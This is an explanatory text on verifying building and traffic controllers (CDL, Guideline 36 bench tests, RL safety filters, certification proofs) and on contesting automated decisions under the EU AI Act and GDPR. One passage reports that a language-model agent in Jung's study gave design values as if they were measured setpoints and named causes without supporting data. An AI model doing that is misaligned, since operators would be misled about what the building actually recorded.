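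In the Control Description Language (CDL), the specification is itself a program. The designer draws a diagram of simple blocks, such as "greater than" or "switch", and connects the outputs of some to the inputs of others. The language defines when each block runs, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. The designer can test the diagram on a simulated building over a simulated year, then export it for other software to translate into a manufacturer's own programming language.

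CDL is now ASHRAE Standard 231. ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2026) announced its publication on 6 March 2026. ASHRAE states that commercial programming tools "shall be able to import and export logic" in CDL or a related file format. Manufacturers have to comply only if a contract or a building code requires the standard.

To check an installed controller, an engineer feeds the same inputs to it and to the CDL reference, then compares their outputs within a chosen tolerance. Take the earlier ventilation rule, which opens the damper further when carbon dioxide passes 750 parts per million and again when it passes 900. The readings here are invented:

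| Time | CO₂ (ppm) | Reference damper | Installed damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 740 | 45% | 45% |
| 9:05 | 760 | 70% | 45% |
| 9:10 | 880 | 70% | 70% |
| 9:15 | 910 | 100% | 70% |
| 9:20 | 930 | 100% | 100% |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the installed controller fails at 9:05 and 9:15 because the contractor added a five-minute delay. If the engineer also allows the two signals to be five minutes apart, the controller passes. A five-minute delay matters little for stale air but would matter a great deal for smoke, so the specification should state the tolerance and the reason for it.

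Wetter and colleagues call this comparison formal verification, but it tests the controller on particular inputs and does not prove that it meets the specification for all of them. If the carbon dioxide had stayed below 900 ppm all week, the comparison would not have tested the top step.

The comparison also misses any fault that the reference and the installed controller share. For example, if the reading hovers around 750 ppm, the reference moves the damper back and forth every few minutes, and an installed controller that copies it perfectly does the same and wears out the damper's motor. The usual fix is a deadband, a small gap between the value that switches something on and the value that switches it off. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Working Report* (2025) on CDL lists deadbands and freeze protection among its improvements to ASHRAE's Guideline 36. Running a specification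 in simulation can therefore expose mistakes in it before anyone installs it.

### A bench test for Guideline 36

Guideline 36 contains ready-made control sequences for common HVAC systems, and manufacturers supply libraries of code meant to follow it. Statewide Electric ETP's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation*, a Californian project, reports frequent inconsistencies in early installations and says the industry has no objective way to test the libraries.

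The project drafted a test method for building controllers. A computer connects to a real controller on a bench, feeds it scripted conditions and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The script can include conditions that a real building seldom meets, so it can test control steps, such as the top one, that might otherwise go untested. The project tried the method on one commercial library and one open-source version. ASHRAE then formed a committee to develop it into a national standard, proposed Standard 236.

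The scripts need testing too, because a script with a wrong expected value would fail good controllers and pass bad ones. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Guideline 36 Conformance Test v2.0* is open-source software that lets manufacturers run the scripts against their products and lets script writers check that each script exercises the intended logic.

A bench test checks the library but not its installation in a building. An installer can still connect the right program to the wrong room's sensor or set the wrong room type. At UC Davis, for example, the automation system controlled a computer classroom as a laboratory.

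### Checking the running building against a rule

*Control Strainer (ConStrain)*, by Lei, Lerond and colleagues (30 June 2026), describes open-source software that checks a building's data against rules, especially the control requirements in energy codes. ConStrain accepts data from a simulation or a real building automation system. Commissioning agents or facilities staff often do these checks by hand, or they buy a vendor's analytics package that may not show how it produces its results.

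To show the need for such software, Lei and colleagues state that a field study found only 50% of the systems observed had correctly configured controls. They don't cite the study, so a reader can't find out how many systems it covered, where they were, or whether one wrong setting was enough for a system to count as incorrectly configured. The figure suggests the problem is common, but it can't support an estimate for buildings in general.

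Energy codes commonly require a ventilation system to stop taking in extra outdoor air when that air is too warm to help with cooling. Under a simplified version of this rule, the outdoor damper may be no more than 20% open while the fan is running and the outdoor air is above 24 °C. To check compliance, software needs readings over time of the fan status, outdoor temperature, and damper position. At each time, it first determines whether the rule applies and, if so, checks whether the damper is within the limit.

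| Time | Outdoor air (°C) | Fan | Damper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 22 | On | 80% | Rule does not apply |
| 12:00 | 26 | On | 20% | Pass |
| 14:00 | 29 | On | 55% | Fail |
| 20:00 | 25 | Off | 0% | Rule does not apply |

This is the same kind of check as an "always" formula in temporal logic. The difficulties come from the data. ConStrain does not convert units automatically. If someone enters the American threshold of 75 °F as 75 while the sensor reports in °C, the rule never applies, because the outdoor air never reaches 75 °C, and the check shows no failures for the year. A report should therefore show how many hours a rule applied as well as how many it failed.

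The damper column may also record the command sent to the damper instead of its position. If the system commands 20% but the damper is jammed at 55%, the check passes even though the building breaks the rule. Long gaps between readings cause a similar problem, because a damper that opens for ten minutes every hour can look closed in hourly data.

A failure also needs interpretation. The damper may have been open at 14:00 because of a fault, or because a manager opened it for a crowded meeting where people were complaining about the air. The software can identify when the damper was open, but someone has to ask the manager to find out why.

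### Simulated buildings as a test for learned controllers

A learned controller has no block diagram to compare it with. Designers can test what it has learned, and engineers in the DeepMind, Google and Trane trials did so with unit tests of their neural networks. Designers also need to know how the controller behaves when it runs a building, and most first try it in simulation. BOPTEST gives each researcher the same simulated buildings and calculates the same indicators for every controller. In the version that Shieh and Fu ran, the ordinary controller operates a simulated office for a one-week warm-up, and the new controller then runs it for two weeks in five-minute steps. The software reports energy per square metre, Kelvin-hours of discomfort, and by how much and for how long carbon dioxide was too high.

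Such a test shows fairly and repeatably how a controller performs in one building, in one stretch of weather. *ThermoForce* (2026), for example, reports 33 to 84% less discomfort and 4 to 9% lower energy use than BOPTEST's built-in controller over three two-week periods in a house with a heat pump. Its controller also kept the house near the lower edge of the comfort band, which the score counts as no discomfort.

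*Counter-Dyna* (2026), which trained RL controllers on BOPTEST, reports the lowest-cost runs among those with less than 30 Kelvin-hours of discomfort in the coldest period. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but the spread across all runs is more informative for a building owner who trains a controller once and may get an average run.

Shieh and Fu's controller starts with two constants that represent how a building responds, which they had originally chosen for a different simulator. When they refitted the constants to the BOPTEST office, energy use in the two heating tests fell by 1% to 32%, but discomfort rose to between 1.5 and 3.8 times its earlier level. Perhaps a more accurate model let the controller run closer to the comfort limit. A test of the first version would have been poor evidence about the second, even though only two numbers had changed.

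Studies are also hard to compare because they express comfort differently. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list one study that reports an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another in which the temperature stayed within 1.2 °C of the setpoint, and a third in which the predicted percentage dissatisfied stayed below 10%, with a minimum of 3.4% in summer. Fanger's formula can't give a value below 5%, so the 3.4% must come from a different formula or an error. The review recommends that anyone who wants to certify a learned controller declare the permitted range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

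### Software that blocks unsafe actions

Penalties in an RL reward can't rule out violations, as the "hard" controllers of Liebeskind and colleagues showed. A safety filter is a separate piece of software between the controller and the equipment. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. As *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for RL, sets it out, the usual filter solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖², subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0

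Here a₀ is the action the controller proposes, s is the building's current state, and B is a function that is zero or negative for safe actions. The filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the controller proposes a setpoint of 16 °C and the lowest permitted is 18 °C, the filter sends 18 °C.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter of about this kind. Its controller can only make small changes to the thermostat setpoint. The software clips the setpoint to a comfortable range, and an ordinary PID loop controls the heating to match it. Clipping guarantees that the setpoint stays in that range under almost any conditions, but the room's temperature can still fall outside it if the heating is too weak or too slow.

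A filter that protects the temperature itself has to act earlier. Suppose a room loses 1 °C an hour with the heating off, and underfloor heating takes two hours to have any effect. If the minimum is 18 °C and the filter waits until the room reaches it, the room will fall to 16 °C. The filter has to turn the heating on at 20 °C.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter using the set of all states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits forever. The filter intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of that set. In the example, a room at 19 °C with the heating off is above the minimum but already outside the set. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the building. If somebody leaves a window open and the room loses 1.5 °C an hour, it will fall to 17 °C even if the heating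 comes on at 20 °C.

*FAITH* points out two other weaknesses. The safe action closest to the proposed one isn't necessarily the best for later cost or comfort. When no action is safe, as in the overheated classroom, the formula doesn't identify the least harmful option.

A large advantage of filters over tests of the controller is that filters keep working when the controller changes. In *From Data to Valves* (2026), software for cooling valves in hot climates learns from the building's own data every night. Testing the controller on Monday therefore gives only weak evidence of how it will behave on Friday, but the software keeps a fixed safety envelope around whatever the controller has learned.

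### Controllers small enough to check completely

Some researchers replace the neural network with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) takes this approach and was funded by the manufacturer Daikin. A designer can train the tree directly or train it to imitate a neural network's choices, which is called distillation.

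An invented tree for a flat might have five endings:

| Conditions | Heating setpoint |
|---|---|
| Nobody home, 0 °C or warmer outside | 16 °C |
| Nobody home, below 0 °C outside | 17 °C |
| Someone home, electricity cheap | 21 °C |
| Someone home, electricity expensive, room below 19 °C | 20 °C |
| Someone home, electricity expensive, room at 19 °C or above | 18 °C |

The specification requires a setpoint of at least 19 °C whenever somebody is home. Three of the tree's endings involve somebody being home, and the last one breaks the rule by setting 18 °C. The designer can find this mistake without a simulation, and after changing 18 to 19 knows that the tree obeys the rule for every combination of readings. A simulation would find the mistake only if it included an expensive hour when somebody was home and the room was warm enough.

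This check needs no model of the building, because it concerns only what the controller commands. Like the clipped setpoint, it doesn't guarantee that the flat reaches 19 °C. It also covers only the tree, so if the designer distils a tree from a neural network, checks the tree and then installs the network, the result doesn't apply to the network. The two may disagree in the unusual situations that matter. Installing the tree avoids this problem, though a small tree may save less energy than the network it imitates. A large tree may save as much, and software can still check it, but people will find it harder to read.

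### Bounds calculated from data

For a controller that is too complicated to check completely, statistics can limit how often it is likely to fail. Suppose an engineer tests it on n days drawn at random from the conditions it will face, and it never breaks a limit. If the true chance of a violation on any day were p, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

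p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 299 clean days, the bound p is 1%. After a clean two-week BOPTEST test it is 19%, which is optimistic because neighbouring days have similar weather and so provide less evidence than 14 independent days. The bound also assumes that the controller stays the same and that future conditions resemble the test, so a thousand clean days in mild winters would not limit the risk at −20 °C.

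In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) aim to prove a stronger result, that no zone will ever leave the band from 20 to 26 °C. They simulated eight zones in Morocco, based on houses at a research site, for a year in ten-minute steps. The proof uses Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much an output can change when an input changes by one unit.

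The idea is to compare each new situation with the most similar one in the records. If the two are close enough, the temperatures ten minutes later can differ by at most a buffer r, which has four parts:

| Source of the difference | Contribution to r (°C) |
|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 0.372 |
| Weather, occupancy and other readings | 0.277 |
| The controller's response | 0.332 |
| Disturbances | 0.016 |
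| Total | 0.997 |

If every temperature in the records is at least r inside the band, the temperature in the new situation must be inside the band. The buffer r also has to be smaller than 3 °C, half the width of the band. Ziadi and colleagues report the difference, 3 − 0.997 = 2.003 °C, as their safety margin. This margin only compares the size of the buffer with the size of the band, and doesn't guarantee that rooms stay 2 °C away from the limits.

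The theorem is sound, but the evidence that it applies is weaker. The theorem requires the recorded temperatures to stay between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. As evidence, Ziadi and colleagues report that all temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, but this range is too wide to show that the condition holds. The theorem also requires every situation the building could face to be close to a recorded one. The researchers measured the distances between recorded situations, but those distances are little help in judging a heatwave unlike anything in the records.

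They also estimated the building's Lipschitz constants from simulation data, so the true values could be higher. One estimate looks odd because it implies that a zone 1 °C warmer now could be almost 35 °C warmer in ten minutes. Overestimating a constant makes the buffer larger and therefore safer, but an error of this size suggests the method didn't isolate the effect it was meant to measure.

The certified controller also differs from the one in the paper's main results. The first version used 2.4% less energy than simple rules, but at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time, so no proof could have certified it. Ziadi and colleagues retrained the controller with a weight of 0.99 on comfort and 0.01 on energy before certifying it. This is a sensible way to get a safe controller, but the 2.4% saving is a result for the first version and shouldn't be attributed to the certified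 one.

### A correct proof and a wrong thermometer

A proof about a model applies to a real building only as far as the model matches the building, and most models assume that sensors report the true temperature. Suppose a certified controller keeps every reading at or above 20 °C, and one sensor slowly drifts until it reads 2 °C too high. The controller holds that room at a reading of 20.5 °C while the air is at 18.5 °C. The proof still holds for the readings. A filter would not intervene, and a rule checker would record a pass, because both rely on the same sensor.

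Designers can allow for a known sensor error by narrowing the range of permitted readings. If a sensor is accurate to within 0.5 °C, keeping the readings between 20.5 and 25.5 °C keeps the room between 20 and 26 °C. But a drifting sensor's error grows, so it will eventually exceed any fixed allowance unless somebody recalibrates the sensor. Independent evidence, like the second water sensor in the cooling-plant trials, can reveal the drift sooner. In a room with one sensor, the best evidence may be an occupant's complaint that it is cold.

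*Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) simulates a related case. In one scenario, a monitoring sensor drifted by 1 °C, and in another, extra equipment added 40 kW of heat to the same zone. Both raised the recorded temperature in the same way, but the damper that admits cool air opened only when there was real heat to remove, so a record of its position can distinguish the two causes. This works because a different thermostat controlled the damper. If the drifting sensor had controlled it, the system would have cooled the room in response to the false reading, and the damper would have opened in both cases.

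### What a building has to measure first

Jung's October 2026 study examines what a building must measure before an AI system's answers and actions can be checked against data. It sets out a fixed list of questions on six subjects, including temperature, energy and air quality. Each question has up to three steps: reporting a value, judging it against a reference, and naming the cause of any deviation. There are 76 steps in all. The share of them that a building's data could support is the upper limit on what can be checked there, however good the AI is.

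Checking whether a room met its temperature setpoint on a given day requires records of both the temperature and the setpoint. If the room missed the setpoint, explaining why also requires the scheduled setpoint, the command sent to the damper or valve, how the damper or valve responded, and the supply air temperature. For air quality, the records needed are carbon dioxide, occupancy and outdoor airflow.

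Few of the real buildings in the study record all of this. Among the 37 with data, the median ceiling was 12 of the 76 steps and the highest was 38. Only 17 had recorded setpoints, so the data from the other 20 can't be used to check whether a room reached its target. One building had carbon dioxide readings and one had occupancy readings. These buildings come from public research collections, so they don't represent buildings in general. The count also overstates what can be checked, because it treats a single carbon dioxide sensor as covering the whole building.

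The data that do exist are often unusable. In eight buildings that Jung examined closely, 25% of the 2,683 recorded series failed a basic quality check. Each of the 104 occupancy sensors reported a single value all year. In those rooms, a rule that applies only "while the room is occupied" would have applied either all the time or never, and the resulting report could still have looked complete.

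Jung also tested an AI agent on these questions, using an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters. On a simulated office with good metering, it answered 96% of the answerable questions correctly. When the data for a question were missing, it usually declined to answer. In a test with only temperature readings, it answered 8 of 128 questions that the data couldn't support, all eight about setpoints. It gave the design value from the building's description, which matched the actual setpoint in four of the eight cases. An operator who relied on those answers would have mistaken a design value for a measurement.

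The agent did much worse at naming causes. Without the sensor reading needed to tell two possible causes apart, it still named one in 48 of 80 attempts. With that reading, it named the right cause in only 33 of 80, although a fixed rule that checked whether the reading had changed got every scenario right. Stronger models may do better, but they can't make up for a missing sensor, and the result is a good reason to check an AI agent's diagnosis with simple rules wherever possible.

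Even less evidence exists about actions. Jung counted the setpoints and commands that an agent could in principle change, and found none in 13 of the 37 buildings. In the other 24, the automation system may still reject instructions from outside software. Before software can check a control decision, someone has to specify what a good one is. Jung did not grade an agent's control decisions, reasoning that they have no objectively correct answer to compare with.

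### When the building passes and people are still cold

All these checks take the specification as given. Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues at the Finnish research centre VTT reviewed how researchers have tested RL in practice in *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (2025). They looked at safety and at how the trials dealt with ethics. They found no systematic ethical analysis of these systems, a lack of long-term studies, and a tendency to control only heating or only cooling instead of the whole building.

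To find out whether a specification is right, a systematic analysis would ask who chose the temperature limits, who was in the building but had no say, and who would be worst affected by an error. A controller can pass every technical check in a trial without anyone asking these questions. A short trial may also end before people get tired of a slightly cold room, and one that covers only heating can't show whether the air became stale.

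Some field trials do ask occupants about comfort. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the three complaints about RL control in Mulayim and colleagues' Indiana trial. The occupants had said they preferred 18 °C for six hours a day and 20 °C for the rest. Two of the complaints came when the setpoint, the room temperature and the recorded preference for that hour were all 18 °C.

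The controller had done what the specification required, so no filter, proof or rule checker would have found anything to correct. It was −11 °C outside on one of those days and 0 °C on the other, so cold walls or windows may have made 18 °C feel colder than the occupants expected when they chose it. They may also have changed their minds. In either case, someone needed to ask them whether 18 °C was still the right temperature.

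## Legal duties and the means to contest an automated decision

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge an automated decision and have it changed. The occupants of the Indiana house could take their complaints to researchers who were collecting them, but office workers and pedestrians seldom have anyone like that to complain to.

Contesting a decision differs from transparency, which means telling people what a system does, and from an override, which replaces a decision at once. Suppose an AI controller turns down an office's heating at 3 p.m. every day, when electricity gets expensive. A screen by the door that explains this makes the system transparent, but the office is still cold. A worker who presses a button for an extra hour of heat has overridden the system, but the heating will go down again tomorrow. To contest the decision, she has to get somebody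 to reconsider the 3 p.m. rule. She may lose, since her colleagues may prefer the lower bill, but the rule must be open to change.

### What a working challenge needs

The worker first needs notice that software made the decision, or she may think the radiator is faulty. She also needs a reason specific enough to dispute. "Energy optimisation" is too vague, but if she is told that "the controller allows 19 °C after 3 p.m. if the price is above €0.30", she can question the temperature, the hour or the price.

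Then she needs a record of the system's objective. More than half of the buildings in Jung's study had no such record. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The system leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

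Her complaint also has to reach someone who can change the outcome, not a receptionist who can only forward it to the software vendor. Finally, repeated complaints must be able to change the specification. If five people each get an exception to the 3 p.m. rule, the rule itself is probably wrong. The misclassified classroom at UC Davis needed this kind of correction, because adjusting the thermostat after each complaint would have left the classification wrong.

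### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The second entry in that annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

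Most disputes over this entry will concern the meaning of "safety component". The definition, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. According to the introduction to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not have a safety function.

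The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, set a narrower test for infrastructure. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. The assessor should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A member state must also have formally identified the operator as critical.

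The Act covers a controller only if it is an AI system, meaning software that infers how to produce its outputs. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Most controllers now running buildings and junctions work this way, so they fall outside the Act however much they affect people.

| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signal controller with fixed rules | Outside the Act | People wrote all its rules |
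| AI that adjusts signals to live traffic | High-risk, if the operator is critical | The draft lists it as an example |
| AI that only recommends signal timings | Not high-risk | It does not change the signals itself |
| AI that shuts down a district heating boiler at dangerous pressure | High-risk, if the operator is critical | It prevents physical harm |
| AI that saves fuel at the same plant | Disputable | It optimises, but an error could leave homes cold |
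| AI thermostat in an office | Not high-risk | It serves comfort and efficiency, and an office is not on the list |

The *traffic controller* qualifies as high-risk because its failure could cause crashes. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a system that can give some road users priority over others, where a malfunction could cause collisions or block ambulances. Components that only prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, don't count as safety components. A signal that never malfunctions but always makes pedestrians wait longest would therefore raise no concern under this test. Google's Green Light, which sends recommendations to engineers, resembles the draft's example of traffic analytics that are not high-risk, although a pedestrian may end up with the same signal timings under either system.

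The *district heating plant* is harder to classify. Suppose its AI lowers the water temperature to save fuel, makes an error in January and leaves a thousand flats cold. The pipes and boilers are undamaged, so under the draft's test the system looks like only an optimiser. But its failure has endangered frail residents, which fits the second half of the legal definition. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), explains that the guidelines are not binding and that, for regulated products, a dangerous failure can be enough whatever the provider intended. The wording of the definition seems to favour including this plant unless a backup would keep the flats warm, but the company could cite the draft in its defence.

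The *office thermostat* is the clearest example of a system outside the high-risk class, though it might qualify through the product route if it also operated a gas burner's safety cut-off. The classification is less clear for a thermostat in a demand-response programme, because the draft includes demand response among the electricity services that critical companies provide. To qualify, the software would still have to protect the grid directly, and the draft excludes energy-demand forecasting from the high-risk class.

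Some of the draft's examples are inconsistent. The draft lists software that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions as high-risk, but it lists very similar software among the exclusions. The public may also be unable to find out which operators are critical because, as the European Commission notes, an operator need not reveal this status even to the company that supplies its AI.

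### What the duties are, and when they start

No operator has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

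ADVANT Nctm explains that the Act covers systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The 2024 text makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Three of the duties in the 2024 text directly concern specification and checking. The risk management duty requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The logging duty requires the system to record events automatically and the operator to keep the logs for at least six months. The human oversight duty requires that trained people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

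These duties help with verification more than validation. A provider of traffic software could choose "at least two seconds of red in all directions" as a threshold and test it thoroughly without asking pedestrians what else to test. A limit on waits at crossings would be just as easy to check, but only if someone includes it in the tests. Logs kept for only six months are useful for a complaint about last week, but the operator may have deleted last winter's data before anyone can compare it with this winter's.

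The Act gives affected people less than it gives inspectors. It creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but excludes the infrastructure entry from that right. It also exempts this entry from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some operators of other high-risk systems must make. Security is a reason for some secrecy, since details of how a grid protects itself could help an attacker. That reason is much weaker for the length of a red light, which anyone can measure.

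Anyone can complain to the supervising authority that an operator has broken the Act. A long wait doesn't break the Act if the system has logged it correctly, so a complaint will lead the authority to check the paperwork and the safety tests but probably won't shorten the wait.

Ståhl and Romani, European trade union officials, object that the Omnibus weakened protection for workers. It took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. They warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus's justification is that the old definition risked covering more systems than the danger warranted. That argument is reasonable for thermostats but poor for systems whose errors can injure someone, which is why the second half of the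 definition is important.

### What a building may know about the people in it

European data-protection law already applies to buildings, whether or not they use AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and requires organisations to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose.

A ventilation system for a room of 40 needs a rough count of the people present. A carbon dioxide sensor or a counter at the door provides that without identifying anyone. Bluetooth tracking of registered devices, like that in the Yokohama trial, shows where each worker sits and for how long, so an employer in Europe would have to explain why a count was not enough. Whether a sensor tracks an individual also depends on where it is installed, since even a simple motion detector in a one-person office records when that person arrives and leaves.

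Consent is a weak basis for such tracking at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. An AI system that uses the desk sensors to monitor staff performance is high-risk under Annex III's employment entry, as ADVANT Nctm describes that entry, even though the same sensors were harmless when they controlled the fans.

These limits make fairness harder to achieve. A controller that makes up for past discomfort needs a record of each person's discomfort, which is personal data. An office can reduce the problem by storing a running total for each person and deleting the daily votes. The law protects health information more strictly, which is another reason to give the controller a person's temperature limit without the diagnosis.

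The GDPR also explicitly gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. If a decision is made solely by automated means and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can usually demand human intervention and challenge the result. A refused loan meets that threshold, but a room two degrees cooler almost certainly doesn't, unless the person has a medical condition that makes it dangerous. Workers can still request a copy of the data held about them, which may supply the record they need.

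Canada's 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making focuses on the decision rather than the safety of the equipment. A federal department that automates an administrative decision about a person must assess its impact, give notice, explain the result and tell the person how to challenge it. The requirements grow stricter over four levels of impact, the lowest of which covers brief, reversible effects. These duties are closer to what the cold office worker needed, but the directive would help her no more than the AI Act, because it doesn't bind cities or private landlords and a change in temperature is not an administrative decision about a person.

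### A charge point that showed its reasoning

The effect of a legal right depends on whether people want to use it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, studied this with a public charge point for electric cars that explains how it shares out power. Such a charge point has to make small decisions all day about who gets how much. If two cars share 11 kW, it might give one 7 kW and the other 4 kW because the first is due to leave sooner.

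The researchers built a prototype with two versions of its screen interface, interviewed project team members and electric car drivers, and grouped the answers into themes. The team members hoped transparency would lead the public to accept the system. The drivers were mostly indifferent to the AI and found the explanations a burden. They also questioned what the explanations were for, since they had no means of control.

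That last answer is the most useful for a designer. A driver who learns that her car is charging slowly because the software predicts she will stay until six can use this information only if she can tell the software she is leaving at four. The study relied on interviews about one device, so it can't show how common these reactions are. Drivers might also care more after a slow charge had left them stranded.

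*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), a second study, examined contestability itself. Camera cars are vehicles that people drive around a city while software analyses images of the streets. The researchers made a video of an imaginary version that residents could dispute, and used it in interviews with 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large city in north-western Europe.

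Civil servants interviewed for the study identified three difficulties with letting residents contest automated decisions. The residents who take part may not represent everyone affected, any new procedure has to fit with the city's existing democratic ones, such as the council, and cities need more staff and skill to run AI responsibly. These obstacles are credible because the civil servants would have to deal with them, but nobody in the study contested a decision. A trial in which residents disputed real decisions would show whether the civil servants had anticipated the right problems.

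### Who reads an algorithm register?

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The City of Amsterdam (2021) describes its register as a place where people can read about the city's systems and send feedback. The Dutch national Algorithm Register held 1,432 entries in May 2026. One is for an Amsterdam system, marked as out of use, that counted pedestrians so the city could step in when crowds became unsafe.

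Published figures on how many residents use these registers are hard to find. The number of entries measures what officials have written. A useful evaluation would also count readers, messages and decisions that changed as a result. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Algorithm register municipality of Amsterdam* (2024) reports that a research project's first insights were mainly organisational, which suggests that finding out what each department used was a large part of the work.

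Many cities have not finished listing the algorithms they use. For *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sent freedom-of-information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It found that the municipalities had poor inventories and little experience of accounting to the public, and it called for mandatory registration. A resident who finds nothing in a voluntary register can't tell whether the city has no such system or has one it didn't list.

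Dingemans, in *Citizens of Amsterdam informing about algorithms is a 'must'*, argues that people should be able to understand a decision that involved an algorithm and object to it. An algorithm register is awkward for this, because a pedestrian stuck at a red light would first have to guess that an algorithm was responsible and then find the right entry. A notice on the signal pole with a phone number would probably help her more. Registers may be more useful to people whose job is to scrutinise algorithms. Suzie Kewal of the Dutch interior ministry, quoted by NL Digital Government, points out that they give regulators a starting point for checking whether an organisation has acted carefully.

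### Ten seconds, twenty thousand times a day

Few people will contest a two-degree temperature change or a ten-second wait, and for most it would be irrational to try. Suppose 10,000 people use a crossing twice a day, 250 days a year, and new timings add ten seconds to each wait. Each person loses 83 minutes a year. If a complaint takes half an hour and has a 5% chance of success, it saves the complainant about four minutes a year on average. Everyone is also better off letting somebody else complain. A critic could conclude that nobody needs a way to contest such decisions and that providing one is expensive.

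But together those people lose almost 14,000 hours a year, whether or not anyone complains. Small, repeated harms therefore suit procedures that consider the combined harm to everyone affected.

One such procedure is a collective complaint. A city could promise to review a crossing's timings whenever ten different people complain about it within three months, and to publish the result. Each person would need only a minute to add their name. EU law already lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the AI Act. This option suits tenants who bought a faulty heating service better than it suits pedestrians, who haven't bought anything.

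An audit doesn't depend on complaints. Once a year, an inspector who doesn't report to the traffic department could take the signal logs for 20 random days, check them with a stopwatch at a few crossings, and compare the waits with the city's limit. In an office, the same inspector could compare temperature records with the comfort band and survey the people who never vote. The technical tests in the previous section would cover much of this checking, provided the results go to someone who can order a change.

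A threshold of ten complaints favours streets with an active residents' association, and an audit detects only breaches of the limits it checks. A man who walks too slowly to cross in the time allowed may be the only person at his crossing with that problem. He would then never gather ten complaints, and an audit of waiting times would miss him because he gets his green light promptly. The city still needs someone who can take his call and add five seconds to the green.
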